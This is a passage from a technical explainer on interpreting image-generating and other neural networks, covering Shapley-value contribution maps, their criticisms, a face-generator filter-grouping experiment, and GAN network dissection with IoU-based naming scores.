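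The input connection excites neuron 0, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the player freezes. Removing both connections restores the score, because there is then no excitation to inhibit. Neuroscientists call such reversals, in which a second injury repairs the damage from the first, paradoxical lesion effects.

In a simplified version, the network scores 0 if the input connection is on and the loop is off, and 1 otherwise. Removing one connection at a time gives the input connection a credit of 0 and the loop a credit of 1. Their Shapley values are −1/2 and +1/2. These correctly add up to 0, because the network scores 1 both with the two connections on and with both off.

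Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to divide the score among the parts. But a single removal correctly shows the effect of cutting one connection in the working network, while the Shapley value is misleading about it, since cutting the input connection does not improve the score. They also measured how strongly each single removal altered the correlations between the neurons' activity. The result agreed with the single-removal ranking and had no relation to the Shapley values. They regard this agreement as false reassurance, and it is weak support in any case because both measures come from the same single removals.

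### Telling backups from partners

To find out why the rankings differed, Fakhar and Hilgetag computed an interaction score for each pair of connections. Kaufman and colleagues define the score as the Shapley value of the pair, treated as one player, minus the value that each member has when the other is off. Written out, it is an average over sets S of the remaining players:

$$I_{ij} = \operatorname{average}_S \big[ V(S \cup \{i,j\}) - V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \cup \{j\}) + V(S) \big]$$

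The interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the backups in the first toy pixel and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the partners. A negative score means the pair achieves less together than the sum of what its members achieve separately, and a positive score means it achieves more. The score therefore distinguishes the backups from the partners, which the credits of one half did not. In the three-filter pixel, a and b have an interaction of −1/2, and c has +1/2 with each of them. In the Space Invaders network, the loop and the input connection had by far the strongest positive interaction.

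For a generator, the interaction score would again be a map, showing where in the picture two filters replace or depend on each other. Dixit and colleagues leave this to future work, and the amount of computation is one obstacle. The 1,987 filters form 1,973,091 pairs, and each set S requires four pictures, so using 100 sets per pair would mean running the generator about 790 million times. Even for 1,275 pairs of connections, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut their sample from 1,000 orders to 100. Better estimators may reduce the computation. The documentation of shapiq, a software library for Shapley values and interactions, lists about ten, including some that fit a regression instead of averaging over sampled orders. Computing interactions only among a few dozen filters with similar maps, as a first step, would also take less computation.

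### Objections to Shapley values

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns a different use, in which the players are the inputs of a predictive model, such as a person's age and income, but much of it also applies to filters.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the additivity axiom. Shapley values would not be unique without it, and game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" because the sum of two games often means nothing. This objection is weak for images, since the sum of several pixel values is the brightness of a region. A related and stronger objection is that when a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same credit, whatever its size. Similarly, if a pixel is the product of one filter's output of 10 and another's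 of 0.1, each filter gets half the credit. That is reasonable if credit is meant to show what happens without the filter, because the pixel needs both. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know which filter to adjust, since adding 1 to the larger output raises the pixel from 1 to 1.1, while adding 1 to the smaller output raises it to 11.

The credits also depend on which filters count as players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input to a model changes the shares of the others, even though the predictions stay the same. The three-filter pixel has the same problem. Without filter b, filters a and c would get one half each. Adding b as a backup for a leaves the pixel unchanged, but c now gets 2/3, and a and b together get only 1/3. With ten interchangeable filters in place of a and b, c would get 10/11. So a group of filters can lose credit because the network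 has spare copies of them. Treating a and b as a single player restores the equal split, but the researcher then has to know which filters belong together before computing the credits.

One repair that Kumar and colleagues discuss is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The order of the layers in a generator is known, but the repair gives an absurd result there. Each layer comes on while every later layer is off, so the picture stays grey until the three colour filters come on at the end, and they get all the credit. Averaging over every order avoids this, but the colour filters still have an advantage. No other filter can change the red values while the red filter is off, which puts the red filter in the position of c.

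The most serious objection for generators, which also applies to zeroing a single filter, is that the network has to process combinations that never occurred in training. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a three-input model whose third input is always the product of the other two, so replacing the third alone produces impossible data. A generator departs much further from its training conditions, because on average half of its filters are off at a given point in an order, and Tousi and colleagues saw image quality fall steeply with far fewer off. A contribution map therefore mixes what a filter does in a working generator with what it does in a broken one, and most of the average comes from generators with hundreds of filters missing.

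One reply is to use conditional Shapley values, which fill in the missing players with values consistent with those still present. The *shapr* software (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) does this for the inputs of predictive models. But Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional values can credit an input the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. In a generator, all activation maps come from the same 100 or so random numbers, so the maps of a dozen early filters may be enough to reconstruct the whole picture. Conditional credits would then measure how much a filter's output reveals about the picture, and a filter with no effect on any pixel could receive high credit.

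The other reply is to train the network with some filters missing, so that removing filters later does not create a condition absent from training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of a face classifier with dropout, which switches off a random half of the filters at each training step. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the original. Removing its most valuable filters did less damage than in the original, although removing the top 30 still ruined its performance. A generator trained this way would be a different network with more redundancy, so its maps would not explain the original.

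Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over all comparisons gives people the explanation they want. They cite an example about beetles whose wings grow unusually long if they live at a certain temperature and have either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. The three-filter pixel has the same structure, with c in place of the temperature, so the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This ranking matches people's intuition, but the fractions add little to the statement that the temperature was necessary and that either mutation would have been enough with it.

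*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can also rank inputs wrongly. For some functions, an input that is irrelevant to a prediction gets more credit than a relevant one, or a relevant input gets exactly zero. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions of any number of yes-or-no variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces these errors to averaging over all sets of inputs. This averaging suits a real game, where every coalition is possible, but some sets of inputs should not count in an explanation.

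The zero-credit case is easy to reproduce with filters. Suppose a pixel is lit when exactly one of two filters, d and e, is on. In the intact generator both are on, so the pixel is dark. Filter d adds 1 if it is turned on first and subtracts 1 if it is turned on last, so its Shapley value is 0, as is e's. Yet removing either filter lights the pixel. The interaction score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so a researcher would notice the pair by computing this score or by looking at the difference images. The proofs do not show how often such cases occur in trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of problematic functions as a topic for further research.

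Shapley values also compare a player that is present with one that is absent, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a player's level is raised. Kumar and colleagues use the function 2 − (x − 1)², which peaks at 2 when x = 1. For an input that averages 0 and typically varies by 1 either way, x = 1 gets a credit of +2. That credit might encourage someone to increase x, but any change from 1 lowers the result. Similarly, a filter with a strongly positive contribution to the brightness of a row of teeth may already be at the level where the teeth are brightest.

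## What did contribution maps show in a generator of faces?

In June 2025, Dixit and colleagues computed a contribution map for every filter in a face generator, grouped filters with similar maps, and switched off whole groups. This changed hair colour and closed a smile. The experiment is the most direct test so far of Shapley values on generated images, but several of its results have simpler explanations than the group names suggest.

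The generator is the DCGAN with 1,987 filters introduced earlier, trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. If each of its six layers except the first doubles the width and height of its input, as in the standard design, the faces measure 128 × 128 pixels and one map holds 49,152 values. The maps of all the filters for the 32 faces then hold about 3.1 billion values, too many to look through.

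*Beyond Feature Attribution* (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, applied the same method to a DCGAN and the same two other kinds of network. It looks like an earlier version of the same work, so its agreement with the 2025 results does not independently confirm them.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Dixit and colleagues first measured how similar each pair of filters' maps are, using the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the values in the two maps rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. They then dropped the minus signs, so −0.8 counts as much as 0.8.

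The result is a network in which every filter is a node and the absolute correlation $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between filters i and j. To divide this network into groups, Dixit and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have stronger links to each other than their overall link strength would predict. It maximises a quantity called modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

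Here $k_i$ is the sum of filter i's links, m is the sum of all links in the network, and δ is 1 if the two filters are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with each filter in its own group and moves filters one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

In an example with four filters, a and b have a correlation of 0.9, c and d also have 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1. Q is −0.25 when each filter is on its own, 0 when all four are in one group, and 0.32 when a is grouped with b and c with d, so the algorithm chooses the two pairs.

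Dixit and colleagues report that other clustering methods failed on these maps. Louvain needs only the table of correlations, not the 1.6 million values for each filter, and it doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. But it nearly always finds groups, even in noise, and the groups can depend on the order in which it visits the filters. Running it many times and counting how often two filters land in the same group would show which groups are stable.

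### Can opposite filters end up in one group?

Dropping the minus signs from the correlations groups filters with opposite effects together. If one filter adds 0.3 to every hair pixel and another subtracts 0.3 from the same pixels, their correlation of −1 becomes 1, the strongest possible link. The Louvain algorithm would put them in one group, although removing both might leave the hair unchanged.

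This is a reasonable choice for finding the filters that affect hair, whether they lighten or darken it, but not for finding the ones that make hair brown. If removing a group of filters turns brown hair blond, the group as a whole darkens hair, but some of its filters may lighten it.

Keeping the signs would not completely solve the problem, because the Pearson correlation first subtracts each map's average. If one filter adds 0.3 to the hair and nothing elsewhere, and another subtracts 0.3 everywhere except the hair, the second map equals the first minus 0.3 at every pixel. Their correlation is therefore 1, although the two filters never act on the same pixel. Cosine similarity, which does not subtract the average, gives 0 for this pair. Repeating the grouping with signed cosine similarity would show how many of the groups depend on discarding the signs and subtracting the averages.

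The correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a filter that changes the picture by a thousandth of a step can be grouped with one that changes it by fifty steps if the pattern is the same.

### Large features first, texture last

Filters in the early layers shaped large facial features, and filters in the late layers shaped edges and texture. Dixit and colleagues call this an "inverted pixel-generation hierarchy" because image classifiers are usually described as detecting edges in the early layers and whole objects in the late ones.

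The order from coarse to fine follows partly from the network's design. In a six-layer DCGAN, one number on a layer 1 map can affect an area of up to 94 × 94 pixels, while one number on a layer 5 map affects 4 × 4. A layer 1 map has only 16 cells, so a filter there can't directly control a detail as small as an eyelash. The early filters must still have learned from training to produce faces rather than other large shapes, but the same order would probably appear in a generator of bedrooms or random blotches.

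Computing the same maps for an untrained generator, with random weights, would separate the two explanations. If those maps also run from large patches to fine grain, the architecture accounts for the order, and only the difference between the trained and untrained networks needs explaining. A measurement, such as how much of each map's variation remains after blurring, would be more precise than "large" and "fine".

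The last layer's three colour filters must have red, green and blue maps in any DCGAN, trained or not.

If all the layers took part in one game, the colour filters would also have the advantage described earlier, and it could be very large. Suppose the red part of the face grows in proportion to the share of the other filters that are on. Averaged over all orders, the red filter then gets half the credit for every red value, and the 1,984 filters in the earlier layers divide the other half. The red filter would therefore get 1,984 times as much credit as the average earlier filter, for a reason unrelated to faces.

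The colour filters could even form their own group for a trivial reason. If each adds the same amount to every value of its own colour, any two of their maps have a correlation of −0.5, because each is zero wherever the other is positive. Dropping the minus sign turns this into a fairly strong link, even though the two filters change none of the same colour values.

Dixit and colleagues do not state whether they ran one game for the whole generator or a separate game for each layer. In separate games, each layer divides up almost the whole picture by itself, so the strengths of credits in different layers are not comparable. In a single game they are comparable, but the colour filters get a large share. Keeping the three colour filters permanently on and recomputing the values would remove this problem with almost no extra computation. The finding about coarse and fine features concerns the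 shapes of the maps, so it should hold either way, but a claim that one layer matters more than another might not.

### Brown hair and blond hair

Dixit and colleagues switched off one or two groups of filters and left the rest on. The changes in the pictures are real effects of removing those filters, whether or not the maps are reliable.

Removing one group of filters turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned blond hair brown. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the generator has separate sets of filters for brown and blond hair.

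Brown and blond, however, are similar hues that differ mostly in brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, a brown might have red, green and blue values of 100, 70 and 45. Adding 100 to each gives 200, 170 and 145, roughly an ash blond. Removing a group of filters that darkens the upper part of the picture would therefore make it look like a "brown hair" group, even if it had nothing to do with hair.

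One way to check is to outline the hair in each face with a separate network and compare the change inside the outline with the change just outside it. If the background next to the hair lightens as much as the hair does, the group of filters controls brightness in a region. Faces with hats or bald heads would also be useful tests, since a group for hair should have little effect on them.

A second simple explanation is that removing filters fades the whole picture. In a DCGAN, a value of zero in the colour layer is mid-grey, so weakening the picture moves every pixel towards mid-grey. Most of the colour values of dark brown hair lie below mid-grey, and most of those of blond hair lie above it, so fading lightens brown hair and darkens blond hair whichever filters are removed. Fading cannot move hair colour past mid-grey, so it could explain a partial change but not a complete one from dark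 brown to pale blond.

Removing each group from faces of both kinds would tell the explanations apart:

| What the removal does | Effect on brown hair | Effect on blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away filters that darken hair | Lighter | Lighter or unchanged |
| Takes away filters that lighten hair | Darker or unchanged | Darker |
| Makes the whole picture fade | Lighter | Darker |

If removing the "brown hair" group also darkened blond hair, fading would be the better explanation. Testing this requires generating a few hundred more faces but computing no new Shapley values.

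### A smile that closes

Removing a third group of filters closed a toothy smile. This result is harder to explain by brightness, because a generator that merely lost the pale band of teeth should produce an open, dark mouth. The remaining filters must have produced lips where the teeth had been.

Radford and colleagues saw something similar when they removed window filters and the generator drew doors or mirrors. In both cases, the removed filters seem to influence a choice between two complete drawings. Removing them switches the generator to the other drawing, which still looks like a picture of the same kind. On this reading, "teeth" is too narrow a name for the group. "Open mouth" or "smile" might be closer, and a smile also raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Measuring the distance between the lips and the shape of the eyes before and after removal would show which name fits.

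Dixit and colleagues also removed the eye group and the teeth group together, which left a dark patch at the eyes. Zero means mid-grey, so missing contributions alone should leave the area greyish. The dark patch means that the remaining filters were pushing those pixels below mid-grey, and that the removed filters had been counteracting them.

An interaction map for the two groups would show whether the teeth group contributed to the patch. If the map is blank around the eyes, the eye group accounts for the patch by itself. A strong pattern there would mean that the teeth group also helps to draw eyes, which would be evidence against calling it the teeth group.

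### Does the generator adapt?

Removing a filter changes the outputs only of filters in later layers, because their inputs change. Filters in the same layer or earlier layers output exactly what they did before. Dixit and colleagues describe the generator as adapting to the loss of filters, but "adapting" is a loose word here, because nobody retrained the network and the remaining weights stayed the same.

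A later filter can still appear to take over. If the removed filter was keeping the later filter's sum below zero, ReLU made the later filter output nothing. After the removal, the sum rises above zero and the later filter becomes active, a response it had already acquired in training.

Batch normalisation can produce a stronger kind of compensation, depending on whether the software is set to rescale the layer's sums with averages stored during training or with averages from the current batch of faces. Suppose a filter's sums are 4 in half of the faces and 6 in the other half. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation turns them into −1 and 1. Removing an earlier filter that always contributed 3 lowers the sums to 1 and 3.

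| Averages used | Normalised sums before removal | Normalised sums after removal | Output after ReLU, before | Output after ReLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from training | −1 and 1 | −4 and −2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Fresh from the batch | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The later filter is inactive in every face when the generator uses stored averages, but with fresh averages it behaves as if nothing had been removed. Fresh averages also make each face depend on the others in its batch, so a filter's map for one face would change if that face were generated alongside different ones. Repeating the removals with stored averages would show how much of the apparent adaptation comes from using fresh averages.

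### Position or meaning?

CelebA comes in two versions, the original photographs and an aligned set in which the same photographs are rotated, scaled and cropped so that the eyes fall in nearly the same place. Dixit and colleagues do not state which version they used, but it was probably the aligned one. The CelebA loader in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, offers only that version, and Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial on DCGANs also downloads it.

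When every face in the training pictures is in the same place, a filter for eyes has the same effect as a filter for "the two patches slightly above the middle", so the generator never has to learn the difference. Each layer 1 filter outputs a grid of only 4 × 4 cells, and the same cells always cover the eyes.

Alignment also affects the grouping. Part of each filter's maps is the same for all 32 faces, such as a bright band at mouth height, and the rest differs between faces. Suppose the constant part is identical in two filters and accounts for nine tenths of the variation in each, while the parts that differ between faces are unrelated. The filters' correlation is 0.9, so they will probably end up in the same group even though they respond to different things about the face. Subtracting each filter's average map over the 32 faces before computing the correlation would lower it to about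 0. If the hair, eye and teeth groups remained after that subtraction, position alone could not have produced them.

Another check uses the small differences in pose that remain in aligned faces. One could outline the mouth in face A and in face B, and measure how much of the teeth group's contribution to face A falls inside each outline. More should fall inside the outline from face A if the group is tied to the mouth, and about the same amount should fall inside both if it is tied to a position in the image. One could also train a second generator on the original photographs, where the position of the face varies, and look for the same groups.

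### How often did it work?

Dixit and colleagues give no success rate for any of the removals, so readers cannot tell whether brown hair turned blond in most brown-haired faces or only in the examples. A rate also needs a rule for what counts as success, such as a rise of at least 50 steps in the average brightness inside the hair outline.

The 32 faces would be too few for a precise rate. If ten of them had brown hair and all ten turned blond, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, because a removal that works 74% of the time succeeds ten times in a row in about one case in 20. With 100 brown-haired faces and no failures, the lower limit would be 97%. Only the contribution maps take much computation. Once the groups are known, testing them on thousands of new faces takes one run of the generator per face and per group. New faces would also be better evidence, because groups found in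 32 faces may partly reflect quirks of those particular faces.

There is also no comparison with random groups, which matters more than the missing rate because a group can be large. If the Louvain algorithm had divided the 1,987 filters into ten groups of similar size, each would contain about 199 filters, and removing that many at once could change hair colour whichever filters they were. A fair control would draw 100 random groups with the same number of filters from each layer as the hair group, remove each group in turn, and count how many removals lighten brown hair as much. The hair group would still be unusual if five of the 100 did, but its name would be meaningless if 50 did.

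The other cases in the same line of work show more specific results. *Beyond Feature Attribution* reports that removing certain parts of the language model Mixtral hindered it in producing a particular language but did not affect its understanding of that language. The equivalent for faces would be turning brown hair blond while the eyes, skin, pose and background stay within a few steps of their original values.

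Without the number of sampled orders, the groups themselves are less certain, because sampling noise weakens correlations. If two filters have identical true maps, but noise adds as much variance to each measured map as the true pattern does, their measured correlation is about 0.5 instead of 1. Computing every map twice, from separate sets of orders, would measure this noise directly. Filters whose two maps disagree should not be in any named group.

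The maps could also be tested against the removals by comparing the sum of a group's contribution maps with the difference image. The sum is the part of the picture that the Shapley values credit to the group, and the difference image shows what disappears when the group is removed. The two can differ a great deal, as they do for the two backup filters in the three-filter pixel. Agreement for the hair group would be a good reason to trust the maps, and the data for this comparison already exist.

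### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated the hair and teeth results or computed Shapley maps for another image generator, such as StyleGAN2. The most similar study is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which also groups a network's channels by their contributions and draws maps for the groups. However, it studies classifiers, and its maps are drawn over the input photograph rather than a generated image.

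The method computes its maps from gradients. For a chosen class, it multiplies the rate at which the class score changes with a channel's output by the rate at which that output changes with each input pixel, then by the pixel's value, and sums the results over the positions and channels in the group. This takes far fewer runs than sampling thousands of combinations, but it does not transfer directly to a generator, which has no input photograph.

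The way it prepares pictures for display would also hide some of what matters in the face experiment. It keeps only the positive contributions, averages over the three colours, smooths the result, scales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies by seven and sets everything above 1 to 1. Any pixel with more than about 14% of the strongest contribution therefore appears at full strength. In the face generator, keeping only positive contributions would remove every darkening contribution, including those that make hair brown.

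## How are filters matched to things we can name?

Dixit and colleagues give no rule for choosing names such as "teeth" for their groups of filters. Bau and colleagues name filters automatically with a method they call network dissection, which compares where a filter is active with where a second network finds an object such as a sofa or a window. The method does not switch filters off, so a name shows only that a filter's activity and an object tend to appear in the same place.

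### Dissection, step by step

Bau and colleagues dissected Progressive GANs, generators with 15 convolutional layers, each trained on one kind of scene, such as kitchens or living rooms. Naming a filter takes five steps:

1. Generate a sample of pictures (1,000 in the 2018 study) and save the filter's activation map for each.
2. Enlarge every map to the size of the picture and highlight the pixels where it exceeds a threshold.
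3. Run a segmentation network on the same pictures. This network marks the pixels that belong to each concept on a fixed list, which in 2020 held 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both highlighted and marked, and divide by the number that are highlighted, marked or both. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU.

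For filter j and concept c, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{j,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(a_j^{\uparrow} > t) \wedge s_c\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(a_j^{\uparrow} > t) \vee s_c\big|}$$

where $a_j^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged activation map, t is the threshold and $s_c$ is the area marked as concept c. The symbol ∧ selects the pixels that lie in both areas, and ∨ those that lie in at least one. The averages over random vectors z come before the division, so a picture without the concept lowers the score if the filter is active there.

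In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of filter and concept. They took the value at which the highlighted area gives the most information about the marked area, measured as mutual information divided by joint entropy. This ratio is 0 if the two areas are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To avoid inflating the result, they set the thresholds on a separate set of pictures.

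Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and a dining table covers 20 of them:

| Threshold | Pixels highlighted | Of these, on the dining table | IoU | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 18 | 18/42 = 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 20 | 14 | 14/26 = 0.54 | 0.20 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0.14 |

The middle threshold has the highest ratio. If the filter also highlights 14 pixels in a second picture without a dining table, the union grows from 26 to 40 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.35.

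The 2020 study used a simpler threshold, the level that a filter's activation exceeds at 1% of positions across all pictures. Each filter has the same threshold for every concept, but large objects can only get low scores. If dining tables cover 20% of all pixels, even a filter that highlights only dining tables has an IoU of 0.05 (1% divided by 20%).

### How good is a match?

The best-known example is a filter in layer 3 of a dining-room generator, which matched dining tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the highlighted area and the tables are equally large, about half of each lies inside the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle, so the filter did not follow one fixed pattern of pixels. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, a filter matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Of the 512 filters in each of these layers, 31 matched tables or their parts in the dining-room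 generator, and 65 matched sofas in the living-room generator.

Part of the mismatch comes from the segmentation network. Its average IoU with the correct outlines was only 23.4% for objects, although it probably does better on common objects like tables.

A filter can count as a match with an IoU much lower than 0.34. In 2018, a filter needed an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75, where pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the highlighting and the segmentation agree. Suppose windows cover 5% of all pixels and a filter also highlights 5%. At an IoU of 0.05, 9.5% of the highlighted pixels lie on windows, compared with 5% by chance. The pixel accuracy is still 91%, because most pixels are neither highlighted nor part of a window.

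The 2020 cut-off of 4% is stricter than it looks because the filter highlights only 1% of the pixels. For the same windows to pass, at least 23% of the highlighted pixels would have to lie on them. A concept that covers a quarter or more of the picture can never pass.

Each filter also gets the highest of 1,825 scores, and some of these will be high because of position alone. A filter that is always active along the top edge will overlap with ceilings, whether or not it helps draw them. Comparing its activation maps with the segmentations of other pictures chosen at random would show how much of the IoU comes from position.

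In layer 5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues count 19 filters for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. The number of part filters is high partly because the list of concepts also includes the top, bottom, left and right halves of each of the 335 objects. A "part" can therefore be the lower half of an oven, and there are over four times as many parts to match as objects.

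To check the names that dissection gives filters, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches where each of the 512 filters in layer 4 of the living-room generator was most active, and asked them to describe each filter in one or two words. For 201 filters, at least half of the answers were the same word. Dissection found a match for 154 of these, and its word was the same as the people's for 104. Most raters judged the name accurate for 149 of the 154. Some of the 47 filters without a match responded to concepts missing from dissection's list, such as the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures.

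In one of the five cases that raters rejected, people answered "sofa" and dissection gave "ceiling", but neither word fully describes the filter. The people saw only the 20 pictures with the highest activity, which mostly highlighted sofas, while dissection used 1,000 pictures, in which ceilings were more common.

### A window filter that is often silent

Filter 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows cover more than 5% of the picture with 800 kitchens without such windows. The filter's highest output in a picture was usually larger if there was a large window. Predicting a large window whenever this output exceeds 8.03 has an accuracy of 78.2%.

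Guessing would be right half the time, so the filter carries information about windows. But the generator often draws large windows while filter 314 is inactive, so other filters must produce those. The name "window filter" is therefore misleading if it suggests that windows depend on this filter.

### Which layers contain the named filters?

In the living-room generator, almost no filters in the first layer match anything, apart from two that loosely follow the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 contain many filters for objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, filters match materials, edges and colours. The kitchen generator has its peak at layer 5, where activation maps have 16 × 16 cells. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected for comparison, the last convolutional layer matched the most objects.

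The face generator's final layers also handled texture and colour, but Dixit and colleagues saw facial features in its first layer, where dissection would predict almost no matches. The main reason is probably that the methods measure different things. Dissection uses activation maps, and a first-layer map has only 4 × 4 cells, each covering about 64 × 64 pixels of a 256 × 256 picture, which is too coarse to follow the outline of a lamp. A contribution map shows a filter's effect on the final pixels, after later layers have turned the coarse signal into a sharp shape. An early filter can therefore match nothing in dissection and still have a large, well-defined effect on the picture.

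The pictures also differ. Sofas appear in many places in pictures of rooms, whereas the faces were probably aligned, so a filter tied to a fixed position can look like a filter for mouths. The face generator also has only six layers, so each must carry out more of the generation. Dixit and colleagues judged the layers by eye, showed three example filters from each, and did not compute a score. Dissecting the face generator with a segmentation network for facial parts would distinguish between these explanations.

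Bau and colleagues also compared three Progressive GANs trained in different ways. Giving the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which discourages the generator from making near-identical pictures, raised the number of different concepts that filters match by more than 40%. Also rescaling the activations at every pixel raised the number of matching filters by 19%. The number of matches and their average IoU also grew as a bedroom generator was trained.

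Better generators may really have more filters tied to objects, but some of the growth in matches could come from the segmentation network working better on realistic pictures. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, the network found sky, ground and buildings, and filters were given those names. The false names largely disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out filters that were most active in unrealistic pictures.

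### Matching without a list of names

A fixed list of concepts leaves out anything not on it, such as the letterbox bars. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) found regions in StyleGAN's pictures without a list or a segmentation network. Each position in a layer has one output from every filter, and they clustered positions from many pictures by the similarity of these outputs. In the first layer with 32 × 32 cells, the clusters matched eyes, nose and mouth in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The only manual work was choosing the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results, which took minutes.

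Each filter then gets a score for each region:

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2\; U_{n,k,h,w}$$

Here A is the output of filter c at position (h, w) in picture n, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and U is 1 if the position belongs to region k and 0 otherwise. N is the number of pictures, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The rescaling makes the squared outputs average 1, so M is the share of the filter's total squared output that falls inside the region.

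*StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) reused the score for all 6,048 filters of a StyleGAN2 generator. It interpreted a score of 1 as influence entirely inside the region, 0 as no influence there, and 0.5 as equal influence inside and outside. But the meaning of a score depends on the size of the region. If the mouth covers 5% of the positions, a filter that is equally active everywhere scores 0.05, and one that scores 0.5 is 19 times as active per position inside the mouth as outside it. The score also measures only activity, so "influence" is too strong a word.

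Collins and colleagues tested whether a filter's activity in a region predicts its influence there. To give one face the eyes of another, they copied the styles of the filters with the highest scores for eyes, stopping once the total activity of these filters outside the eyes reached a set limit. They measured the change at every pixel in 50,000 generated faces. For eyes and mouth, the changes stayed mostly in the intended region, but editing the nose also slightly altered other parts of the face. Realism fell a little, with the FID rising from 4.4 to 5.4. So in StyleGAN, a filter's activity is a useful guide to which region its style will change, though it works better for eyes and mouths than for noses.

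In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) sorted filters into clusters instead of positions. For each layer of StyleGAN2, they trained a small network to tell which filter had produced a given activation map. The network compresses each map into 10 numbers, so maps with similar layouts get similar numbers. They averaged each filter's numbers over 1,000 pictures, then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the filters of each layer into three to five clusters.

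Broad and colleagues changed one cluster at a time and found clusters for the eyes, the nose, texture and the highlights on a face. Removing the eye cluster made the generator fill the area with skin. The 512 filters are split into five clusters of about 100 on average, so a name like "eyes" describes the joint effect of many filters. The evidence is a selection of pictures, with no count of how often each change works.

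In a generator of churches, the apparent role of one cluster of filters depended on the intervention. Setting the cluster's outputs to zero removed a small roof behind some foliage but hardly changed the rest of the picture. Multiplying them by five removed the trees and altered the building behind them. Broad and colleagues conclude that removal alone can't show what a filter does. Removal can indeed miss an effect, but outputs five times their usual size are rare or absent in training, so the trees may have disappeared as much because later layers were overloaded as because of the cluster's normal role.

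### Testing the scores

IoU is one of many scores for how well a name fits a filter. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 scores and used a small example to show how some of them fail. In the example, a filter in an image-recognition network is active on pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the filter is active on three of the six pictures.

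| Proposed name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that activate the filter (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right name.

Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check 18 scores for how well a concept matches a filter. The first deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the name too narrow. The second adds wrong labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Five scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two standard measures for rare categories, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many failures occurred with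 filters that are rarely active. Plain accuracy, for example, barely changes when nearly all pictures neither activate the filter nor show the concept. For the same reason, the pixel accuracy rule in dissection excludes very little.

The most common way to check a filter's name with people is to show them the pictures that activate the filter most and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures recall, so it rewards names that are too broad. The check of the living-room generator had this weakness, because people saw only the pictures that activated each filter most.

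Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Another comparison used filters whose function was known in advance, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation separated right from wrong names better than IoU, averaging 0.88 out of 1 against 0.81. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the threshold causes the difference, since it reduces a filter's output to "high" or "not high". Their experiments used classifiers and language models, but the scores depend only on two lists of numbers, one for the filter and one for the concept, so the same weaknesses should appear in generators.

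A name can also change with the sample of pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a margin of error for several scores. For IoU, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

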